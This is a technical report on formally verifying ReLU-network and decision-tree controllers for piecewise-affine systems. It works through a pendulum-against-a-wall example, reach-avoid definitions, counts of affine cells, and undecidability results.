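# Verifying neural-network and decision-tree controllers for piecewise-affine systems

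## What does it mean to certify a learned controller?

A controller is a rule that sets a machine's motor commands many times a second, based on measurements of how the machine is moving. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from equations of motion. Increasingly, they train them instead, by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by imitation of another controller, and the result is usually a neural network. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, list aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots as fields that already use neural controllers. Certifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the machine under its control meets a written specification from every starting state in some set.

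Training gives no such proof, because a controller can earn a high average reward, or score, while failing badly from a few starting states. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) adds that learned controllers are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data and are vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes of input. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct, offer a remedy, provided that someone first describes the machine, the controller and the requirement mathematically.

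### Plant, controller, closed loop

The state x of a machine is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future motion. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. The control input u is what the controller chooses, such as a motor torque. The plant is the machine being controlled, modeled as a function F that maps the current state and input to the next state, x' = F(x, u), where the prime marks the next time step, not a derivative. The controller is a function g from states to inputs. Substituting g into F gives the closed loop, x' = F(x, g(x)), which maps each state to the next. Applying this map repeatedly produces a trajectory, and if there are no random disturbances, the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

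This report covers the case where F is piecewise affine. An affine rule is a linear one plus a constant, x' = Ax + Bu + c. A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities; in two dimensions, it is a convex polygon. A piecewise-affine (PWA) system divides its state space into polytopes and has one affine rule, called a mode, in each. *A Symbolic Approach to Controlling Piecewise Affine Systems* (Tůmová, Yordanov and colleagues, 2010) defines the class this way. *Sampling-based Polytopic Trees for Approximate Optimal Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2018) divides states and inputs jointly, so the mode can depend on the input as well as the state.

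Such models arise wherever a smooth law changes abruptly. A robot's hand meets no force until it touches a table, and a roughly proportional force afterwards. A motor delivers the commanded torque up to a maximum and then saturates, so its torque is an affine function of the command with a flat section at each end. A thermostat switches a heater on and off. Sadraddini and Tedrake also mention traffic networks and gene circuits. Where the true motion is curved, an engineer can linearise it around several points and use each linear model near its own point. As Tůmová and colleagues note, PWA systems can approximate nonlinear dynamics as closely as one likes, and there are techniques for fitting them to experimental data. A closer approximation needs more pieces, however, and the number of pieces almost entirely determines how hard a proof is.

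Two kinds of learned controller fit this setting. A ReLU network passes the state through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum y of its inputs and outputs max(0, y). Every unit is affine on either side of a threshold, so the network is a continuous PWA function. A decision tree tests a condition at each node, typically whether one coordinate of the state is below a constant, follows the matching branch, and applies the input given at the leaf it reaches. If each leaf holds a constant, the input is constant within each region and can jump at the borders. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that two nearly identical states can therefore receive very different inputs. A PWA plant with either kind of controller forms a PWA closed loop.

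### A pendulum beside a springy wall

The example throughout is a pendulum that stands upright beside an elastic wall. A motor applies a torque u to the pendulum, and the wall is on one side at an angle of 0.1 radians. In metric units, the pendulum has mass 1 and length 1, gravity is 10, and the wall has stiffness 1,000. Marcucci, Deits and colleagues (2017) used this system in *Approximate Hybrid Model Predictive Control for Multi-Contact Push Recovery in Complex Environments* as a first test before turning to a simulated humanoid that steadies itself against nearby surfaces. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019) later used it in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* to test verification of neural networks and decision trees.

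Write θ for the angle and ω for the angular velocity. Close to the vertical, gravity contributes an angular acceleration of 10θ, the motor contributes u, and beyond 0.1 the wall contributes −1,000(θ − 0.1). Time advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, during which the model holds each rate of change constant. This gives θ' = θ + 0.01ω everywhere, and for the velocity

ω' = 0.1θ + ω + 0.01u, if θ ≤ 0.1 (no contact),

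ω' = −9.9θ + ω + 1 + 0.01u, if θ > 0.1 (contact).

The coefficient −9.9 is 0.01 × (10 − 1,000), and the constant 1 is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1, where 0.1 is the wall's position. At θ = 0.1, the first rule gives 0.01 + ω + 0.01u, and the second gives the same value, −0.99 + ω + 1 + 0.01u. The plant's dynamics therefore have a kink at the wall but no jump, consistent with the continuity that Marcucci and colleagues assume of their models.

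The pendulum must stay within |θ| ≤ 0.12 and |ω| ≤ 1, and the torque within |u| ≤ 4. The goal is to reach the box [−0.05, 0.05] × [−0.5, 0.5] around the upright position. Sadraddini and colleagues chose this box because a standard linear controller is known to bring the pendulum to rest from anywhere inside it, so the learned controller only has to bring the pendulum into the box.

No controller can keep the pendulum within its angle limit from every state. For example, a pendulum at θ = −0.1 with ω = −1 is falling fast on the side away from the wall. Even with the full torque of 4 applied at every step, the angle goes to −0.11, then −0.1197, then −0.1291, which is past the limit. Any smaller torque lets it fall further. If a verifier reports this start as unsafe, the cause is the motor's limited torque, which retraining the controller cannot change.

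*Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) uses the same pendulum example with different numbers, starting the wall at θ = 0 and giving it a stiffness of only 2. At that stiffness, gravity outweighs the spring during contact, so the wall slows a fall but never reverses it. In the stiff model, the wall throws the pendulum back, and the bounce may help a controller or make it fail.

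### What a test run proves

The obvious way to check a controller is to simulate it. In a deterministic model, one run shows exactly what happens from its starting state, and a failed run is a counterexample to any claim that the controller is safe for a set containing that state. Researchers call the search for such runs falsification. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry uses falsification widely because it scales, but that it cannot provide formal guarantees.

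The permitted states form a continuum, so a finite number of runs cannot test them all. If the starting states that lead to failure fill a thousandth of the region, a thousand independent random tests will miss all of them with probability 0.999 to the power 1,000, about 37 per cent. More tests reduce this probability but never bring it to zero. If the failing states form only a line, they have no area, and random tests have zero probability of hitting them.

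Learned controllers can fail in thin regions surrounded by safe states. When Sadraddini and colleagues mapped small ReLU networks on the pendulum, one group of plots contained a slim unsafe region between about θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.10, inside a large safe one. A tester sampling around there would see mostly successes, even though a very small push could move the pendulum from a safe start to an unsafe one. The researchers could not train networks of that size by reinforcement learning, so they used supervised learning, and the networks still performed poorly. The result is therefore evidence that such failures exist in learned controllers, but it gives little evidence of how common they are in good ones.

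A test run doesn't show what would happen from nearby initial states. In a piecewise-affine (PWA) closed loop, we can infer this for some of them, because trajectories that pass through the same pieces in the same order follow the same affine rules throughout. Every verification method for such systems uses this property in some form.

### Reach the goal, avoid the rest

A reach-avoid specification names a goal set G and a forbidden set A. In its plainest form, a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … satisfies it if

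there is a step t with x_t in G, and x_s lies outside A for every s from 0 to t.

Temporal logic, a notation for stating requirements about sequences of events, expresses this with the *until* operator, as "not A *until* G". For the pendulum, A is every state outside the limits on θ and ω.

Published definitions differ from this form in ways that can change the answer. The crude controller u = −10θ illustrates the differences. It is a ReLU network with two hidden units, since −10θ = 10·max(0, −θ) − 10·max(0, θ). Away from the wall, its torque cancels gravity exactly, so ω' = ω and the pendulum moves at constant velocity. If the pendulum starts at θ = −0.12, the edge of the permitted range, the model's rules give the following results for various starting velocities, with each step lasting 0.01 seconds.

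| Starting ω | Steps spent in the goal box before the wall | First step outside the limits | Fate of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | none | 1 | unsafe |
| 0 | none | never | trapped |
| 0.1 | 70 to 170 | 364 | safe |
| 0.5 | 14 to 34 | 49 | safe |
| 0.6 | none (too fast) | 41 | unsafe |

The last column uses the plain definition, in which a start is safe if its trajectory reaches the goal before breaking a constraint, unsafe if it breaks a constraint first, and trapped if it never does either. Both safe starts break a constraint later, after crossing the box. The slower one bounces off the wall and drifts out past −0.12 on the other side. The faster one presses so far into the wall that it passes 0.12 before the spring turns it back. In practice, another controller would have taken over inside the box.

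Sadraddini and colleagues define the safe region as the states from which all trajectories reach the goal in finite time, and the unsafe region as those from which all trajectories leave the permitted set in finite time. Read literally, these definitions put the start with ω = 0.5 in both regions. Their algorithm stops a trajectory at whichever event comes first, so a start counts as safe only if its trajectories reach the goal before leaving the permitted set. The definition has no deadline, so a start with ω = 0.001 counts as safe even though it needs 7,000 steps, or 70 seconds, to drift into the box. Slower starts take longer without limit, so no finite deadline would cover them all.

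Schilling and colleagues fix a set of starting states and a maximum number of control cycles, then ask whether every trajectory reaches the goal within that limit without first touching the error set. They don't restrict what happens after a trajectory reaches the goal. Their plant moves in continuous time, so the condition applies at every instant, not only at the control steps.

The stricter 2026 definition by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues requires the system to avoid the forbidden set at every step up to a horizon T, even after it reaches the goal. In temporal logic, the full requirement is "eventually G, and always not A". With T = 100, the start at ω = 0.5 fails because the pendulum visits the box at step 14 but exceeds 0.12 at step 49. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett keep this form but let the forbidden set change from step to step, which suits a moving obstacle.

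A subtler difference lies in the order of two quantifiers. Let I be the set of starting states. Compare

(1) for every x₀ in I there is a step t ≤ T such that x_t is in G;

(2) there is a step t ≤ T such that for every x₀ in I, x_t is in G.

Under (1), each start may reach the goal at its own time, while (2) requires all of them to be in the goal at the same time. So (2) implies (1), but the table shows that the converse fails. Let I contain the starts at θ = −0.12 with ω from 0.1 to 0.5, and let T = 100. All of them enter the box by step 70, but the fastest leaves after step 34 and the slowest does not arrive until step 70, so they are never all in the box at the same step.

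Akinwande, Katz and colleagues use both forms. Their forward property, which follows trajectories onward from I, is (1). Their backward property, which requires the states that land in G after exactly t steps to include all of I, is (2). They correctly present each set of properties as sufficient for safety, but failing the backward property does not show that a controller is unsafe. The same distinction arises with the disturbances in their model. The forward property requires all disturbed trajectories from a given start to be in the goal at the same step, so a disturbance that only delays arrival can make it fail.

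(1) and (2) coincide at the deadline if the goal is absorbing, meaning that a trajectory that enters G stays there, because any trajectory that reaches G by step 70 is then still in G at step 70. Schilling and colleagues use this assumption to reduce their problem to two set comparisons: the states reachable at the deadline must all lie in G, and no state reachable up to then may lie in the error set. A model can always make the goal absorbing by stopping each trajectory when it first enters G, but this does not show that the physical machine would stay there.

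### A verdict or a map

So far, we have taken the starting set I as given and asked a yes-or-no question. We can instead leave I unspecified and ask for all the states that would qualify as starting states. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between forward properties, which concern the trajectories from a given initial set, and backward properties, which characterise the initial states from which safe trajectories can start.

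For the crude controller, suppose that I consists of the starts at θ = −0.12 with ω from −0.1 to 0.6. The verdict is no, and a single counterexample justifies it. The map shows that starts with ω above 0 and up to 0.5 are safe, the start at exactly 0 is trapped, and the rest are unsafe. An engineer can use the map to decide where to use the controller, whereas the verdict shows only that the controller is imperfect, which the engineer probably already knew. Sadraddini and colleagues argue for maps for this reason, and add that a designer could combine controllers whose safe regions cover different parts of the state space.

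The argument for mapping the whole safe region works well for the pendulum, whose state space is easy to plot. With a dozen state variables, a full map may be infeasible, and the operator may care only about a modest set I of starting states around a planned route. It is then better to ask whether the system is safe from every state in I. A map can also answer that question, since any certified safe region that contains I proves that I is safe.

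Trapped states should have their own colour on the map. An obvious example for the crude controller is the motionless pendulum it balances at the wrong angle. Real examples are less clear-cut. For some of the networks in the 2019 experiments, a patch of the state space stayed unlabelled, and the researchers saw the pendulum there repeatedly hit the wall and bounce off. It broke no constraint but made no progress. Strictly, such a patch is unclassified, meaning that the algorithm has not yet labelled it. Calling it trapped is a claim about what its trajectories do forever, which no finite simulation can establish on its own.

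A method that produces verdicts or maps is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything true of the kind in question. A proof method must at least be sound, and a common way to ensure this is to over-approximate. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that exact sets of successor states are generally intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers, so one computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every successor. If this larger set contains no forbidden states, the real trajectories avoid them too.

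Over-approximation can cause false alarms. In the earlier example, the trajectories that start with ω between 0.1 and 0.5 lie on a slanted line from (−0.08, 0.1) to (0.08, 0.5) after 40 steps. The smallest upright box around that line also contains the point (0.08, 0.1), which no trajectory occupies at that step. If there were a small forbidden patch at that point, a method that stores only the box could not rule out a collision, even though none happens. Such a method is sound but incomplete. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett describe for neural networks. It splits the problem into smaller cases, over-approximates each, and continues until every case is proved or one yields a real counterexample.

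Some methods are complete only in a weaker sense. Sadraddini and Tedrake call mixed-integer optimisation sound and complete for planning a PWA system's motion, but only for a fixed number of steps. Schilling and colleagues prove relative completeness, meaning that their procedure is exact whenever its two subroutines are. The map-making algorithm of Sadraddini and colleagues is probabilistically complete under two assumptions, one about how it samples starting states and the other about how large a region it can certify around each. As its running time grows without limit, the safe and unsafe states it has not labelled shrink, with probability one, to a set without interior.

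## How do a controller and a plant combine into one piecewise-affine map?

A proof works with the controller's affine pieces, but a network file stores weights and a tree file stores tests, so the pieces have to be computed. The piece around a given state can be found by running the controller once on that state and recording which units are on in a ReLU network, or the result of each test on the path to the leaf in a tree. As long as these all stay the same, the controller is an affine function of the state. The condition for each unit or test result to stay the same is a linear inequality.

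### Networks: one activation pattern, one affine rule

Take a network with two hidden layers, which computes

z₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), z₂ = max(0, W₂z₁ + b₂), u = W₃z₂ + b₃.

Each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a vector of constants, and max acts on each entry separately. The last layer has no max. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) describes this option as common. With a max there, u could never be negative, so a motor could push in only one direction.

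Run the network on some state and record which units have a positive weighted sum (on) and which do not (off). This record is the activation pattern. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of the first layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and D₂ the same for the second layer. For every state with this pattern, applying max gives the same result as multiplying by D, so

u = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

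Multiplying out gives u = Kx + k, with

K = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and k = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

A deeper network only adds factors to the products.

The same substitution also gives the region where the affine rule holds. Once the pattern is fixed, the weighted sum entering each unit is an affine function of the state, a·x + β. For a first-layer unit, a and β come straight from W₁ and b₁. For a second-layer unit, they come from W₂D₁W₁ and W₂D₁b₁ + b₂, so they depend on the first layer's pattern. A unit that is on contributes the inequality a·x + β ≥ 0 to the cell, and a unit that is off contributes a·x + β ≤ 0. A network with N units therefore gives N inequalities, which together cut a polytope out of a bounded state space. States with a·x + β = 0 may belong to both neighbouring cells, because the unit outputs zero there whether it is on or off. Vincent and Schwager (2022) derive the inequalities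 in this form in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*. The formula printed in the 2019 paper by Sadraddini and colleagues reverses the inequality for units that are on.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) contains a small network that illustrates the procedure. It has two inputs, p and q, and two hidden layers of three units each. The weighted sums in the first layer are p, q and −q. If the first layer outputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, the weighted sums in the second layer are −z₁ + z₂ − z₃, z₂ and z₃. The network adds the first and third outputs of the second layer and subtracts the second.

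At p = 1, q = 2, the first-layer sums are 1, 2 and −2, so the units are on, on and off. The second-layer sums are then 1, 2 and 0, so those units are also on, on and off. For all inputs with this pattern, the second-layer sums are q − p, q and 0, and the output is (q − p) − q = −p. The six units give the constraints p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, −q ≤ 0, q − p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ 0, which reduce to p ≥ 0 and q ≥ p.

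Some of the inequalities are usually redundant. An inequality a·x ≤ b is redundant, and can be removed, if the maximum of a·x subject to all the other inequalities is at most b. Finding that maximum is a linear program. Vincent and Schwager report that a faster bounding-box check can find up to 90 per cent of the redundant inequalities before any linear programs are solved.

### Trees: one leaf, one cell

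A tree requires no matrix products. The cell of a leaf is the set of states that satisfy every inequality on the path from the root. At a node with the test x_i ≤ t, where x_i is one coordinate of the state, the left branch adds the inequality x_i ≤ t and the right branch adds x_i > t. The 2019 paper has another sign error here, because its formula for the right branch negates x_i but not t. When every test involves a single coordinate, the cell is a box with at most two sides per coordinate, however deep the tree is. If the leaf holds a constant input, then K = 0 and k is that constant.

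Sadraddini and colleagues describe their method as handling trees with "linear decisions and leaf values", but they define only single-coordinate tests and constant leaves, and their experiments also use constant leaves. Their method would work just as well for the more general trees. A test a·x ≤ t on a weighted sum of coordinates, called oblique in the literature, gives a leaf's region a slanted side, and a leaf with an affine rule supplies K and k directly. The tool *dtControl* represents controllers as trees and supports both single-coordinate and oblique tests. Its paper, *dtControl* (2020), notes that oblique tests can make a tree much simpler.

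Ren, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees*, train trees with oblique tests and affine leaves to imitate model predictive control, which at each step optimises the inputs over the next several steps and applies only the first. For a linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost, this control law is a continuous PWA function, and they prove that a tree of finite depth can reproduce it exactly. For a two-state plant whose law has three pieces, a trained tree of depth 2 matched the law with no measurable loss of performance. For a four-state plant, the law has 58,227 pieces and an exact tree would need a depth of at least 16. Ren and colleagues instead trained a tree of depth 8, which performed 0.46 per cent worse. A proof about the original law would not carry over to this smaller tree, because the tree is a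 different function with its own cells.

A tree's output can jump between leaves even when the law that the tree imitates is continuous, as Ren and colleagues point out. *ShardNet* (2026), a paper on training neural controllers under hard constraints, defines PWA functions on closed regions and requires the outputs to agree wherever two regions meet. A tree with jumps breaks that requirement, so a verifier must either assign each border state to the leaf that the tree uses there or treat both rules as possible, which is sound but may cause a false alarm.

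### Joining controller and plant

Suppose that the state lies in a plant mode with the rule x' = Ax + Bu + c and in a controller cell with the rule u = Kx + k. Substituting the second into the first gives

x' = (A + BK)x + (Bk + c).

This rule holds on the intersection of the two polytopes, which is itself a polytope and forms one affine cell of the closed loop. If the mode also depends on the input, as in the definition *ShardNet* uses, its inequalities have the form Hx + Ju ≤ h. Substituting u = Kx + k gives (H + JK)x ≤ h − Jk, which depends only on the state. The closed loop has at most one cell for each pair of a plant mode and a controller cell, and usually fewer cells than pairs because many pairs do not overlap.

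If both parts are continuous, one can also regard the closed loop as a single ReLU network. The pendulum's wall is already a ReLU unit: the two velocity rules from the previous section are the same as

ω' = 0.1θ + ω + 0.01u − 10 max(0, θ − 0.1).

*Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) starts from this equivalence and treats a piecewise-linear closed loop and a ReLU network as the same object. Any tool that finds the cells of a network can then also find those of a closed loop. The equivalence does not cover tree controllers with jumps, because a ReLU network is always continuous.

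### The pendulum with two units

Let s = θ + 0.1ω, which is the angle that the pendulum would have a tenth of a second later if its velocity stayed constant. Consider the hand-written controller

u = −15 max(0, s) + 10 max(0, −s).

The controller is a network with two hidden units. It applies more torque when the pendulum leans or moves towards the wall than when the pendulum falls away from the wall. Within the limits |θ| ≤ 0.12 and |ω| ≤ 1, |s| is at most 0.22, so the torque never exceeds 3.3 and the motor's limit of 4 adds no further pieces to the map.

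Two units have four conceivable activation patterns. If s > 0, only the first unit is on, and u = −15θ − 1.5ω. If s < 0, only the second is on, and u = −10θ − ω. Both are off on the line s = 0, which has no area, and they can never both be on. So the controller has two cells, the plant has two modes, and there are four pairings to examine. Without contact and with s > 0, the second row of A + BK is

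(0.1 − 0.01 × 15, 1 − 0.01 × 1.5) = (−0.05, 0.985).

The other pairings work in the same way. The rule for the angle is θ' = θ + 0.01ω in all of them.

| Plant mode | Controller cell | Rule for the velocity |
|---|---|---|
| no contact | s ≥ 0 | ω' = −0.05θ + 0.985ω |
| no contact | s ≤ 0 | ω' = 0.99ω |
| contact | s ≥ 0 | ω' = −10.05θ + 0.985ω + 1 |
| contact | s ≤ 0 | no such states within the limits |

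The last pairing is empty because θ > 0.1 and s < 0 together require ω < −1. So the closed loop has three cells with interior points.

Three starting states illustrate the three possible outcomes. The first, (0.1, 0), is safe. The pendulum starts at rest, just touching the wall, and moves back towards the upright position without leaving the first cell. It enters the goal box at step 54, a little over half a second after the start, at about θ = 0.0497 and ω = −0.146.

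The pendulum starts at (−0.1, 0), at rest on the side away from the wall. There the torque of 1 exactly cancels gravity, as it did under the crude controller u = −10θ. The pendulum never moves, so this starting state is trapped.

From (−0.1, −0.5), the pendulum is already falling. The angle goes to −0.105, −0.110, −0.115, −0.1197 and then −0.1245, which breaks the limit at step 5. Even the full torque of 4 could not keep the angle within its limit, so this start is unsafe under any controller. From the trapped start, however, a stronger push would have brought the pendulum back.

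The second rule determines what happens from every start with θ < −0.05 and ω ≤ 0. Adding θ' = θ + 0.01ω to ω' = 0.99ω gives θ' + ω' = θ + ω, so the sum of angle and velocity stays constant in this cell. The velocity shrinks by 1 per cent at each step, so the angle drifts towards the starting value of θ + ω. The angle never rises along the way, so s stays negative and the pendulum stays in the cell and outside the goal box. If θ + ω is below −0.12, the angle passes the limit after finitely many steps and the start is unsafe. Otherwise the angle never passes the limit, and the start is trapped.

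The argument also covers states that move slowly towards the goal. A start at θ = −0.1 with ω = 0.04 approaches −0.06 but never reaches it. On this side of the goal, the trapped states fill the parallelogram where θ is at least −0.12 but below −0.05 and θ + ω lies between −0.12 and −0.05, about 1 per cent of all permitted states. Two lines of algebra on the affine rule prove that every state in the parallelogram is trapped, which no finite simulation could do. The result holds only if the gain on that side is exactly 10. With a gain of 11, a pendulum at rest at −0.1 would slowly return, and with a gain of 9 it would slowly fall.

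A composition of affine rules is affine, so a single rule can cover a trajectory that crosses several cells. Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at θ = 0.11, pressed into the wall. It follows the contact rule for six steps, leaves the wall at a velocity of about −0.41, then follows the first rule for twelve steps and is in the goal box at step 18. Composing these eighteen steps gives one matrix and one constant, which apply to every start with the same sequence of cells. A pendulum that starts at rest at θ = 0.12 also spends six steps in contact, but it leaves the wall at a velocity of about −0.80. It soon crosses into the second cell, passes through the angles of the goal box at a speed above 0.65, which is too fast to count as reaching it, and exceeds the limit on the far side at step 37.

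### How many cells are there?

A network with N units, each on or off, has at most 2^N activation patterns. This bound is 4 for the two-unit controller and 1,048,576 for a network with 20 units. Real networks have far fewer patterns. For example, in a network with a single hidden layer and two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane. The first line cuts the plane into two cells. If the lines are in general position, the second adds two more cells, the third adds three, and so on, so 20 lines give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 cells. For n inputs and many units, the number of cells is close to N^n/n!.

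In a deeper network, the boundaries of later units bend where they cross those of earlier units, and bent boundaries can enclose many more cells. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that this seldom happens in random networks. Under assumptions about the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases, a network with N units and n inputs has on average at most (TN)^n/n! cells per unit of volume, where T is a constant that does not depend on depth. They also counted cells in two-dimensional slices of the input space as networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the number stayed near N²/2. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since training could increase T. Vincent and Schwager quote the rougher figure N^n as a better estimate than 2^N.

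Their examples are consistent with this. A random network with two inputs and two layers of ten units had 166 cells, fewer than the 211 of a single layer of 20 units. A network with two layers of 20 units, trained to reproduce an oscillator with two state variables, had 248 cells, compared with N²/2 = 800 for N = 40 units. For networks with a few hundred units, Vincent and Schwager put the number of cells in a given input set at up to 10⁵ or 10⁶.

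The exponent n, the number of state variables, affects the number of cells more than the size of the network does. A single hidden layer with 100 units in general position divides a two-dimensional state space into 5,051 cells and a twelve-dimensional one into about 10¹⁵.

The number of cells also grows when the map covers several time steps. Applying a closed loop T times is the same as running T copies of its network end to end, and the oscillator's map grew from 248 cells for one step to 33,946 for ten. The largest closed loop that Vincent and Schwager treated models an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. It combines networks for the camera image, the controller and the aircraft's motion into one. The state has only two variables, the distance from the centreline and the heading error, but the closed loop has 93,298 cells, and finding them all took 44 hours.

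There is probably no quick way to know the number of cells in advance. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting them exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The number also depends on how a cell is defined. In their six-unit example, seven of the 64 conceivable activation patterns occur, five of those seven occur on regions with interior points, and the network uses only three different affine functions. A verifier that defines cells by activation pattern will therefore sometimes split a region that could be a single cell.

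A decision tree has one cell per leaf, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d cells, regardless of the number of state variables. On the pendulum, a tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves and, with two plant modes, at most eight closed-loop cells. One can convert a ReLU network into an equivalent tree, but the tree must have enough leaves to cover all the network's affine pieces.

A verifier does not need the full list of cells. Vincent and Schwager build the list by moving from each cell to its neighbours, whereas Sadraddini and colleagues compute a cell only when a simulated trajectory enters it. Computing a cell takes one run of the controller, the matrix products above, and one inequality for each unit or test, plus the inequalities for the plant's mode.

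## Can a reach-avoid question always be decided?

No algorithm can answer every reach-avoid question about PWA closed loops, even though the closed loop follows a single rule inside each affine cell and a verifier can compute any cell it needs. A yes-or-no question about a family of systems is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every member of the family, and undecidable otherwise. Whether a reach-avoid question is decidable for a family of PWA closed loops depends on whether there is a deadline, whether the state space is bounded, and how the closed loop can change the state in one step.

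### A decision tree that runs a program

Schilling and colleagues prove that reach-avoid questions are undecidable for tree controllers, even with about the simplest plant possible. The plant's input is the rate of change of its state, which in discrete time gives x' = x + u. For any given program, they construct a tree that makes the plant execute it.

The programs run on a two-counter machine. It has two counters, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions. Such a machine can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can tell for every one of its programs whether the program eventually stops. In the construction, the coordinates x₁ and x₂ hold the counters and p holds the number of the current instruction. The tree finds the instruction with the tests p ≤ 1, p ≤ 2 and so on, and below each outcome there is a small subtree:

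| Instruction k | Test | Input added to (x₁, x₂, p) |
|---|---|---|
| add 1 to counter 1 | none | (1, 0, 1) |
| subtract 1 from counter 1, if possible | x₁ ≤ 0 | true: (0, 0, 1); false: (−1, 0, 1) |
| jump to instruction l if counter 1 is zero | x₁ ≤ 0 | true: (0, 0, l − k); false: (0, 0, 1) |
| stop | none | (0, 0, −k) |

The only starting state is (0, 0, 1), the goal is the plane p = 0, and no states are forbidden. Only a stop instruction can bring p to 0, so the trajectory reaches the goal if and only if the program stops.

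For example, a program might have three instructions: add 1 to counter 1, jump back to instruction 1 if counter 2 is zero, and stop. Its tree has four leaves. The state goes from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2) and so on forever. If the jump tests counter 1 instead of counter 2, the state goes from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 2), (1, 0, 3) and then (1, 0, 0), which is in the goal. It is easy to see which of these two trees reaches the goal, but an algorithm that could decide this for every tree would also decide which programs stop.

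With a deadline, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. ("Complete" has a different meaning when applied to verification methods.) To show that the problem belongs to PSPACE, Schilling and colleagues guess a starting state and simulate the system from there, storing only the current state and a step counter.

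To show that the problem is among the hardest, they simulate a computer whose memory is limited to the cells that its input occupies. For an input of n symbols, the plant has n + 4 coordinates: one for each symbol, two for end markers, one for the computer's internal state and one for its position in memory. The tree looks up the internal state, the position and the symbol at that position, and the leaf makes the required changes. The paper gives the size of the tree as proportional to the sum of the numbers of internal states, symbols and cells, but its own example has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves, so the size grows with their product. The theorem still holds because the product is also polynomial.

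The deadline in this proof is the number of configurations the computer can be in. With three internal states, four symbols and an input of length 50, the deadline is about 3 × 10³³ steps but takes only 112 binary digits to write. Both proofs use a single starting state, so the difficulty comes entirely from how long the trajectory can run.

### Does a bounded state space help?

Unlike the counters, which can grow without limit, the pendulum must stay within fixed bounds. For the plant x' = x + u with a constant at each leaf, a bounded state space restores decidability. If the leaves hold whole numbers, a trajectory from a given start can only visit states whose coordinates differ from the starting ones by whole numbers, and a bounded region contains finitely many of those. The trajectory must therefore reach the goal, leave the region or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats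 forever. The same argument works if the leaves hold fractions, because the possible states are then more closely spaced but still finite in number.

The argument fails once the closed loop can also scale the state. The state can then store a counter with value c as the number 2⁻ᶜ, so that 0, 1, 2 become 1, ½, ¼. Adding 1 to the counter halves the number, subtracting 1 doubles it, and the counter is zero if the number exceeds ¾. A single coordinate y can hold both one of the counters and the number k of the current instruction, as y = k + 2⁻ᶜ. Adding 1 to that counter and moving to the next instruction is then the affine rule y' = k + 1 + (y − k)/2. Two coordinates in a bounded rectangle are therefore enough to run any program, and the same simple plant can run it if the tree has affine leaves.

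Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) show in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that two dimensions suffice. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues prove in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* that it is also undecidable, in dimension two and above, whether all trajectories of a PWA system converge to zero. In *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1999) study classes of systems for which basic questions of stability and control are undecidable or computationally intractable. One special case they consider has only two pieces, with one linear rule on each side of a plane.

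Nobody knows whether a reach-avoid question can always be decided in one dimension. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023) writes the problem as a loop that replaces x by a₁x + b₁ if x < c and by a₂x + b₂ otherwise, until x equals a target t. If no two values of x lead to the same next value, the paper's algorithm can decide whether the loop stops. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025) reports that the general case is still open, even with two pieces. A machine with inertia needs at least a position and a velocity, so its state has more dimensions than this open case.

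ReLU networks raise a further difficulty because they are continuous, while the rules above jump from one instruction to the next. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) gets around this by storing a computer's memory as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. The memory 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Numbers that begin with 1 are below ½ and those that begin with 3 are at least ¾, so a continuous function can change from one value to the other in the gap between them.

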